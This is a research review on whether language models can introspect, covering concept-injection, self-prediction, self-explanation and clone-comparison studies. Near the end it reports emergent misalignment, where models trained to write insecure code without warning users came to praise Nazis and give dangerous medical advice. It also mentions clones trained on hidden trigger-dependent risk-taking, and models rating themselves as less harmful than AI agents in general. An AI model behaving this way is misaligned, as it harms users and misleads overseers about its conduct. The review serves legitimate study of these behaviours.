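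Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When the researchers did inject a concept, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent trials, depending on where in the network they injected it.

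Lederman and Mahowald added a control that resembles a sibling comparison. While injecting a concept into Qwen, they asked it whether *another* model had received an injection. With injections at many places in the network, Qwen answered yes as often as it did about itself, which suggests that injection there made it more likely to say yes to questions of this kind. At other places, it answered yes more often about itself. But at one of these, it also answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still find evidence of real detection, because these rates were lower than the rate for Qwen's own injections. Subtracting only the rate of yes answers in uninjected trials would have overstated how much Qwen detected.

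Qwen was poor at identifying the injected concepts. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that they often name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found more information about the concept in an open model's output probabilities, up to 1.66 bits of the roughly 3.2 needed to identify one of nine concepts perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could raise the probability of the right word directly, without the model recognising anything.

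### Which siblings can detect an injection?

Lindsey found that some base models often reported an injection whether or not there was one, and that none did better than chance overall. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used checkpoint siblings of OLMo 3.1 32B to find the point in training where this changes. The base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, both had many false alarms. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. After DPO, false alarms fell to almost zero, while the model still detected some injections.

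The checkpoints differ by a whole stage of training, so the study also fine-tuned clones of the pre-DPO checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs. A clone trained with ordinary DPO reported an injection 14.4 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The difference was only 0.6 points for a placebo clone trained with shuffled preferences, which suggests that the preferences mattered and not just the extra training. A clone trained to imitate the preferred answers did worse than chance, at −13.5 points.

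Training on any one type of data was enough to produce some detection, and no type was necessary, so the training needn't have taught models about injections in particular. Post-training may have taught them to deny unusual claims about themselves unless something inside the network overrides the denial. The study found internal features that fit this explanation. Weakening Gemma 3 27B's tendency to refuse requests also raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

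### Depending on a state and representing it

Injection experiments show that a report can depend on an internal state. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent that state as its own. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the activations, but the program would contain no description of them. Similarly, a model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review without introspecting on it.

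Comparing a model with its sibling can't distinguish these cases. The simple program and a model that really monitored itself would both detect an alteration in their own network that a sibling couldn't know about, so both would have a large self-advantage. The comparison tests whether a report contains information that the sibling lacks, but not how the model uses that information to produce the report.

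Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a model's report on its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state internally, without the model reading the answer off its earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, which Lindsey calls metacognitive. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that this last requirement is met.

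Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to find out what models detect. They left the activations unaltered and put a misleading instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. They then asked the model to choose between no intervention, a manipulated prompt and altered activations. Llama 3.1 70B had detected injections in the original design with few false alarms, but it now performed near chance and chose altered activations too often. Qwen3 32B mostly said that nothing had happened. These models seem to respond to anomalies in general, whatever their source.

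Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They think detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. In their experiment, they kept the text the same and injected a concept at one of ten marked words or not at all. The model had to name the position or say "none", and they scored only its first token, before it could read any of its own output.

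Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. Qwen3 4B averaged 54 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B 44 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 66 per cent. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so rates for ordinary concepts would probably be lower. When they replaced the concepts with random numbers of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

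A general tendency to say yes couldn't produce these scores, because the model had to name a position. But it could do this by finding the word whose activations stand out, much as it finds a relevant word in a text. The researchers identified one small group of components that affected whether the model reported a change and another that helped to select the position, which explains more of the mechanism than a behavioural test could. Whether this mechanism represents the model's own state depends on what counts as such a representation, and comparing the model with another sibling would not settle that question.

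### Would larger models do better?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might succeed where their open models failed. Their results for models with at least 70 billion weights showed no advantage either, but that analysis had no seed variants, and the closest relatives in it were base and post-trained versions of the same model. They therefore compared near-identical models only at 7 and 13 billion weights.

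Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models. They asked each model how often it would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user objected, then correlated its predictions with its measured behaviour. Models predicted themselves very poorly without seeing the test questions, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the questions raised it to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted the model's own behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

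When shown the questions, the larger models did slightly better than the smaller ones, scoring 0.36 against 0.32 on the four tests used for this comparison. But their predictions fit the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so any improvement probably came from understanding AI systems in general. This evidence is weakened because little of a model's behaviour was specific to it on two of the four tests. Blandfort and Pawar left out the tests with AI agents, where models differ widely from one another, because some large models each behaved almost the same way from one situation to the next.

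Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and $\pi$*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, without special training. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its answer before writing it. In another, it had to predict which side it would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

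The other models were unrelated, though, and the researchers chose tasks on which different models give different answers. A model could therefore do best on itself by working out its answer in advance, and a seed variant might do that equally well. Naphade and colleagues didn't control for similarity, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that seed variants do as well as the model itself.

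Size can't fully explain the conflicting results, since Zou and colleagues found that models with as few as 4 billion weights could locate an injection. The kind of state a model reports on may matter more. To report which sentence it finds more probable, a model would have to add up the log probabilities of each sentence's tokens, which next-token prediction never requires. An injected concept is a large change in activations that is present when the model answers. Word prediction is an intermediate case because it involves the probabilities of just two words, which a model does compute when it predicts the next token, but Song and colleagues still found no advantage there.

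## Does training a model to explain itself give it an advantage over its siblings?

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at predicting and explaining its own behaviour. On several tasks, the trained model explains or predicts its behaviour better than a model from another family that was given the same training. Close relatives are harder to outperform, and in one study several of them explained a model's features about as well as the model itself did. The best evidence that a model has an advantage over its siblings comes from experiments in which their behaviour had diverged.

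### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues defined a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model, given the first model's training data, does not. They tested this by asking models hypothetical questions about their own behavior. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The hypothetical question shows the model the same words and asks for the second character of the completion it would give, which is "u". The model has to reply without first writing out the completion.

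Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks, then tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. A second model trained on the same number of examples did worse at predicting the first. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, while Llama's accuracy at predicting itself was 48.5 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

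Training also made models better at predicting how likely their different answers were, even though the training examples included only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A perfect self-predictor would give "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. On this task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7. When GPT-4o and Llama were trained on each other's answers instead, the error fell only to 21.3.

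The main objection to these results is that the two models weren't matched. To get the second character right, GPT-4o has to predict that Llama would write "Fuji" rather than another mountain, and it can't infer that from thousands of Llama's answers to other questions. A second model trained with Llama's recipe might well write "Fuji" too, without access to the first.

The definition requires a closer control than GPT-4o, because it specifies that the second model has the first model's training data. A seed variant would have had that data, but GPT-4o had only examples of Llama's behaviour, which Binder and colleagues assumed would work about as well.

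Another of their experiments did compare siblings. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its answers to other prompts too, but the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Its predictions had shifted towards its new behaviour, although most were still wrong. Binder and colleagues argue that another model given the same training would be unlikely to change in the same way. That is reasonable for a model from another family, but a sibling might change very similarly.

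Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting features of their own long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. They could predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, but other models could predict this too. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

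### Explaining features inside the network

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained models to explain a network's inner workings as well as its answers. They tested the "privileged access hypothesis", that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four core hypotheses in research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

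The main experiment concerned features, which are directions in a network's activations that are each active on a particular kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers took features of Llama 3.1 8B from a public collection that included a short description of each one, and trained several explainers to produce the descriptions. An explainer received the numbers that make up the feature in place of a word, along with a question such as what the feature encodes. The "self" explainer was a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, while the model it explained stayed frozen.

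The first column of scores shows another language model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how closely the explainers' descriptions of new features matched the published ones. The last column comes from a harder test, where the explainers had to describe a complete set of activations at one word, something they had never trained on. The score is 100 times the correlation between where the description implies the pattern should be active and where it was active.

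| Explainer | Relation to Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Larger model in the family | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest known feature | No trained explainer | 58.5 | 38.9 |

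On new features, the model beat Qwen by about 6 points, but the differences between it and its two closest relatives were within the margin of error. On complete activations, the post-trained version scored about 3 points lower than the model, while the previous version matched it. Qwen did worse there than the simple method in the last row, which copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set.

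On the same text, Llama 3 8B's activations were about 97 per cent similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 85 per cent for the post-trained version and 0.1 per cent for Qwen. Networks that start from different random weights usually arrange their activations differently, so the two Llama versions probably share much of their training. A direction that represents city names in one is likely to represent them in the other.

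Every explainer received the same numbers, so none had evidence that the others lacked. If the model's relatives count as outside observers, their tie with the model shows that its access wasn't privileged. But the relatives may have done as well because they use the same internal code, in which case they share the model's access.

The larger Llama model provides some evidence of how much this code matters. Its activations differ in size from the smaller model's, so the researchers gave it a trainable conversion from the smaller model's activations to its own. The larger model scored 63.9 on new features when the conversion started from random numbers, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations. A different model can therefore do most of this task if it has a good conversion. On complete activations, the better conversion raised the larger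 model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below the 49.7 that the smaller model scored on its own activations.

A seed variant with different starting weights would help separate the explanations, because it would have nearly the same knowledge as Llama 3.1 8B but a different internal code. If it explained Llama's features as well as Llama did, shared knowledge would be enough. If it did badly until it had a translation between the two codes, the code would matter more. The five models in the experiment didn't include one.

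The near-tie also has a statistical explanation. The researchers tested ordinary features, most of which probably mean the same thing in all three small Llama models, so a relative that described its own version of a feature would usually be right about the target too. The disagreement items here would be the features that the relatives use differently, and we can learn little about them from an average over all features.

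A sibling can score higher than the model itself at describing that model's features. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 9B, the base model scored 43.5 on its own features and the post-trained version scored 57.1 on the same ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5. Post-training had probably made Gemma better at writing descriptions. Because the experiment compared two reporters on only one target, that extra skill could hide any special access the base model had.

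Two further tasks had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B explain both themselves and each other, so the crossed formula applies. In one, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, and the explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint and what it would then be. Qwen was right about itself 83.4 per cent of the time and about Llama 56.7 per cent. Llama was right about itself 63.8 per cent of the time and about Qwen 58.1 per cent. The self-advantage is

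(83.4 + 63.8 − 56.7 − 58.1) / 2 = 16.2 points

In the other task, the researchers replaced some of a model's activations with activations from a different sentence, and the explainer had to predict the effect on the output. The self-advantage was 8.4 points. Neither task included a closely related model, so differences between model families could explain both figures.

### When explanations follow a change in behaviour

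Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to explain how removing a cue would change its answers. A correct explanation might be that the answer would change to B without the cue. During training, a penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but some still shifted. The researchers then scored the explanations against the model's behaviour both before and after training.

The experiment used three kinds of cue: a suggested answer to an exam question, an instruction framing a story in which the model had to judge someone's conduct, and a description of the user making a request that the model might refuse. Without training, the model explained only 14 to 18 per cent of cases correctly, even with a few examples in the prompt.

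On the exam questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88 per cent of the time and the earlier checkpoint's behaviour 78.5 per cent of the time. When the two behaved differently, the explanations matched the trained model's current behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for the exam questions, 82 per cent for the stories and 63 per cent for the requests. All the explanations it had trained on described the earlier checkpoint, but it explained itself better than it explained that checkpoint. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

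They also trained the fresh copy of the original model as an outside explainer. The copy learned from the changed model's current answers and explanations, while the changed model had learned only from explanations of the earlier checkpoint. The copy still scored about 10 points lower at explaining the changed model than the changed model did at explaining itself. Since both started from the same weights, differences in pretraining can't explain the gap.

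But the outsider's answers had drifted too, and its explanations matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to explain. This suggests it was partly describing itself instead of the other model. The training questions encourage this because they are about how "your" answer would change. The gap may therefore partly reflect the outsider answering for itself, and not just information it couldn't learn. Binder and colleagues also asked their outside models about "your" output, but expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome any confusion.

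#### What the penalty does

The training minimised the sum

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the second term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. With λ at zero, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fit the earlier checkpoint better than its current self. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, and making the penalty stronger didn't change the gap much.

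Guo and colleagues hypothesise that the training explanations must remain mostly true of the model as it changes. If they do, the model can learn to give them by drawing on whatever produces its own answers. If its behaviour drifts too far, that method produces explanations that don't match the training ones, and the model has to learn to describe something other than itself.

To test this, they rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share was true of the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent were true. At 60 per cent or below, the model became poor at explaining either itself or the checkpoint. Its behaviour stayed about equally far from the original throughout, so coupling depended on the accuracy of the explanations rather than the model's distance from its starting point.

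In another test, the researchers replaced Qwen's explanations with ones that were correct for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53 per cent of cases. Even when all the explanations came from Llama, the trained Qwen model still explained itself better than it explained Llama or the original Qwen, though its accuracy on itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent. This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold between 60 and 70 per cent. The rewriting experiment used five times the usual learning rate, and false explanations did little damage at the usual rate, so the threshold probably depends on the training settings.

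Other results count against the hypothesis more directly. At higher learning rates, the model drifted further from the checkpoint, so the old explanations fit it less well, but its preference for its current behaviour grew. The rank of the LoRA adapter also mattered. Rank is the width of the adapter's thin tables, and it limits how complex a change the adapter can make. The model had no advantage in explaining its current self at ranks up to 80, but an advantage appeared at rank 96 and increased up to rank 256. Low-rank adapters also changed the model's behaviour less than full fine-tuning did, which should have helped if the hypothesis were the whole explanation.

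#### Evidence from inside the network

Guo and colleagues also looked for overlap between the computation that produces an answer and the one that explains it. They paired exam questions that had the same hint, which changed the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question to the other at many places in the network and measured the effect on the model's answer. They repeated this while the model was explaining what would happen without the hint. If both tasks use the same computation, the places that affect the answer should also affect the explanation.

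The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in a sibling trained without the penalty, and 0.20 in the original model. The siblings make the result more convincing because all three models read the same questions, and some correlation would be expected from the shared text alone. The overlap was less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint. Copying activations in one direction affected both that answer and the explanation, but copying in the other direction didn't, and the effects were about half as large. This is a weakness because the answer without the hint is what the model has to report.

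In a further experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions, such as which made-up label belongs to a made-up crystal. It was never trained to explain these answers, but 90.5 per cent of the time it correctly explained how a hint affected them. A sibling that had not seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance. The experiment shows that the model's skill at explaining extended to new behaviour without training on new explanations. It doesn't demonstrate privileged access, because the sibling had no way of knowing the answers.

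### Explanations of more varied behaviour

A planted hint is a simple cause, and researchers know in advance where to find it. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes in real conversations. An AI investigator read a model's responses, picked out something unexpected and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

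The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moved the frequency by no more than 15. Each model trained on 23,944 such questions. In this study, Qwen and Llama models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.

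Training greatly improved the models' accuracy. But Claude Opus 4.8, with no training on either model, did about as well or slightly better just by reading the conversation and the proposed edit. A reader who knows how language models behave can apparently predict most of what the trained models could. The selection of questions may contribute to this result. An outside investigator had to notice each behaviour and think of a possible cause, so behaviours with causes that only the model could detect would be less likely to enter the test.

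Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied explanations from models without special training. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and other details, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other language models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case that differed in at most two details. They made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. The value of an explanation was

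(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it removes 30 per cent of the errors.

Explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors, depending on the model. To test for privileged access, the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. They used the three best models from each family:

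| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) In every family, models' own explanations were better than those from other families, which provided roughly 90 per cent of the same benefit. Some of the difference could come from models rereading the reasoning they had written before answering. That can't explain Gemma's advantage, which was the smallest, because Gemma doesn't write out such reasoning.

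Mayne and colleagues left out explanations by other models in the same family, so their result shows an advantage over models from other families but leaves open whether a sibling's explanation would have been as good. Two models can make the same decision about a patient for different reasons, one because of age and the other because of blood pressure. Each model's own explanation would then best predict its later decisions. But a sibling that gave age the same weight as the first model did could write an equally useful explanation without access to that model.

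### Why the results differ

The advantage seems to depend on the kind of behaviour the model has to predict. It is clearest on tasks with very short answers, such as one letter on an exam. Binder and colleagues suggested self-simulation as the mechanism, and long responses are harder to simulate because each word depends on the ones before it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the figures were 79 and 82 per cent for the two tasks with single-choice answers, and 63 per cent for requests to which the model wrote a full response. Karvonen and colleagues' questions also mostly concerned full responses, and the advantage disappeared in their tests.

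Answer length could also explain why tests with hints disagree. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the model had to answer with only a letter. Binder and colleagues' test included changes of mind after a follow-up question, which depend on the earlier conversation. The models also differed, so answer length is only one possible reason.

The measured advantage also depends on the comparison model. Knowledge that a sibling would share could explain some or all of the advantage over other families. Among siblings, the result depends on the items on which the models disagree. Guo and colleagues found an advantage over very close siblings because they could separate the items on which behaviour had changed. The study of features found no advantage, but it averaged over features that the relatives probably shared. The two results are compatible if training teaches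 a model to report whatever its own network computes, and siblings usually compute the same thing.

Differences in how similar the models are can't explain Karvonen and colleagues' result, since Qwen and Llama are unrelated. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that varied behaviour may require more training data. On this view, a model can benefit from access to itself only after it has learned how the target generally behaves. The study of features found the opposite pattern on its own task, where Llama's head start was largest when data were scarce. With less than 1 per cent of the training features, Llama had reached 71 per cent of its final score on new features, while Qwen had reached 35 per cent.

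The training method may also explain why Qwen lacked an advantage on varied behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with adapters of rank 64, below the rank at which Guo and colleagues first saw coupling in the same model. They also tried a penalty that kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged, but it didn't improve the predictions. Low rank doesn't always remove an advantage. Binder and colleagues found one in Llama using adapters, and in the study of features an adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. The existing runs don't show whether a larger adapter would have given Qwen an advantage on varied behaviour.

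## Do self-reports follow a habit given to one clone and not to another?

Clones let researchers test self-reports without training a model to explain itself. A researcher copies one model and fine-tunes each copy on examples of a different habit, without naming the habit. For example, one copy might learn to always choose a gamble over a sure payment, and the other to do the opposite. The researcher asks each copy in a new conversation how it makes such choices.

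Both copies share everything the original model learned, including what people write about risk and about AI models. If each copy's report matches its own habit and not the other's, shared pretraining alone can't explain the match.

### Risk, insecure code and a word game

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this test in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). Using only example choices, they trained some models to seek risk and others to avoid it. Asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, one model answered "Risk-seeking", as quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Other models learned to write code with security holes and could state that their code was insecure. A third group learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first.

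In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three tasks on open Gemma and Qwen models. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the trained habit 100 per cent of the time for risk, 82 to 85 per cent for code and 56 to 72 per cent for the word game, depending on the word and the size of the adapter. Their tables give no rates for the original models before this training, which might also sometimes call their code insecure.

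One of their checks works like a comparison between clones. They trained one copy of a Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then extracted the main direction in which training had moved each copy's activations. Adding the risk direction led to reports of insecure code in only 18 to 22 per cent of answers, and adding the code direction led to reports of risk-seeking in 10 or 11 per cent. So the training doesn't seem to make a model describe itself badly in every respect.

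### Does the training only strengthen a concept?

Pretraining may already link these habits to their descriptions, since writers call gambling risky and programmers call certain code insecure. Fine-tuning on risky choices could strengthen a model's concept of risk, which would change both its choices and its self-description. Its report would then fit its own habit better than its sibling's, without the model having examined itself.

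Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism of this kind in Gemma 3 12B. They trained clones on risky or safe choices with an adapter in a single layer. The adapter added almost the same direction to the activations at every word they checked, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the safe clone, the words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for "reduce" in several languages. Training a fixed direction from scratch, without an adapter, also produced the self-reports.

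Researchers disagree about what this means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the reports as evidence of privileged access, and suggests that the mechanism is similar to the one that detects injected concepts. But the model might just have a stronger concept of risk, in which case it might also call other people risk-takers. Asking each clone about somebody else would help distinguish the two explanations.

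The result was different when Wang, Engels and colleagues trained clones in a more complicated habit, taking risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The clones followed the trigger almost perfectly in new prompts but were worse than the original model at reporting that they had one. Betley and colleagues had better results on this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training.

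### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used habits that pretraining could not have described. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100. For Macbeth, these covered attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. A positive weight meant that the shopper wanted more of something, and a negative one that they wanted less. Each option's score was

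w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted so that attributes with different units are comparable. The shopper always chose the option with the higher score.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices, 50 per shopper, without including the weights in the training data. They then had each model make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the habits well but not perfectly.

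In separate conversations, the models saw two options and had to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without choosing between the options. The trained clones' reports correlated with the weights they were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The untrained originals' reports correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense about what shoppers want therefore explains little of the clones' accuracy.

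Each clone learned the weights for all 100 shoppers, so the study had no two clones with different weights for the same shopper. The invented example below adds that comparison. Three clones of one model learn different weights for Macbeth's condo. In each clone's column, the first number is the weight it uses and the second is the weight it reports. The original model has learned none of these weights, so only its reported weights are given.

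| Attribute | Clone A | Clone B | Clone C | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 / 50 | −20 / 40 | 20 / 60 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −40 / 20 | 60 / 30 | −60 / −20 | 10 |
| Natural light | 20 / −10 | −80 / −40 | −40 / −10 | 50 |
| Quiet | −60 / −40 | 0 / −10 | 80 / 40 | 50 |
| Walkability | 0 / 30 | 40 / 30 | 0 / −20 | 30 |

Correlating every report with every clone's weights gives:

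| | A's weights | B's weights | C's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's report | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.39 |
| B's report | 0.24 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| C's report | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.73 |
| Original's report | 0.55 | −0.78 | 0.59 |

The clones' reports correlate with their own weights at 0.72 on average and with each other's at 0.03, a self-advantage of 0.69. The reports still partly reflect common sense, since clone B reports a preference for a large condo when its weights slightly favor a small one. The original's report correlates with clone C's weights at 0.59 by chance, which happens easily with only five numbers, so a real test needs many shoppers. Plunkett and colleagues' correlations cover 500 weights for each model.

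The results with random weights are better evidence against the pretraining objection than the results with insecure code. Pretraining had already linked the word "insecure" to code like the training examples, but no pretraining text describes how much Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the weights were as likely to favour small, dark condos as large, bright ones. Strengthening a single concept can't produce hundreds of unrelated preferences. The objection still partly holds, because a model learns from pretraining that someone who keeps choosing quiet condos values quiet. Fine-tuning could associate Macbeth with quiet, and both the choices and the report could come from that association.

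Choosing a habit's content at random isn't enough to test self-reports if the habit itself can produce the report. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to begin its answers with arbitrary labels, then asked what its first word was likely to be. It learned to predict the labels, but it could answer this question just by giving a label, as it had been trained to do. They also limited its possible answers to the 50 labels. Plunkett and colleagues kept the habit from producing the report because their models chose between A and B but reported five numbers.

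### Learning a habit before being able to describe it

If models automatically learned to describe a habit as they acquired it, the habit and the description should appear together during training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the shopper experiment on Qwen3 models and found that accurate reports lagged well behind the habit. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, with no training on reports in between, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

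Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest in the size comparison began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers couldn't explain. A clone may therefore have learned a habit even if it can't describe it.

The delay seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. When the researchers removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, they found that the accurate checkpoint relied on parts five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one did. The 14-billion-parameter model normally reported its preferences badly, but did much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough that the network's existing mechanisms for describing things can use it.

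The researchers also used the two checkpoints to make 32 pairs of closely matched models. Both models in a pair learned the same new shopper from the same data, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. The researchers then measured how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Individual scores overlapped between the groups, so the method can distinguish the groups but can't establish whether a single model reports accurately.

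### Stored knowledge or live monitoring?

This evidence suggests that a model's accurate reports and its choices draw on the same stored preference. It doesn't show that the model observes itself choosing. People can know that they prefer quiet flats without observing how they decide at each viewing, and a model might store the fact that Macbeth wants quiet and retrieve it when asked.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning may have taught the models, as a side effect, to report the right preference weights without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes the same distinction between stored self-knowledge and real-time monitoring. Comparing clones can't show which one produces the reports, because each clone would have stored different preferences and would report its own most accurately in either case.

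A better test would change how a model makes a decision without changing its stored preferences. A model that monitored its decisions should report the change, but one that relied on stored knowledge would give its usual answer. Stored knowledge can also go out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions could describe how it behaved before the training.

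### Placebo clones

Research on emergent misalignment shows why a trained clone should be compared with a placebo-trained clone as well as with the untrained model. In emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. In the first experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

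*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls from that experiment. The secure clones trained on the same requests but with safe code as the answers, which tests whether training on code alone causes the harm. The educational clones trained on the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as a class, which tests whether the insecure code is harmful in itself or only when the model seems to be deceiving someone. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests.

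A placebo can still have effects of its own. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained secure and insecure clones of four models and had GPT-4o score their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better aligned:

| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
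| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

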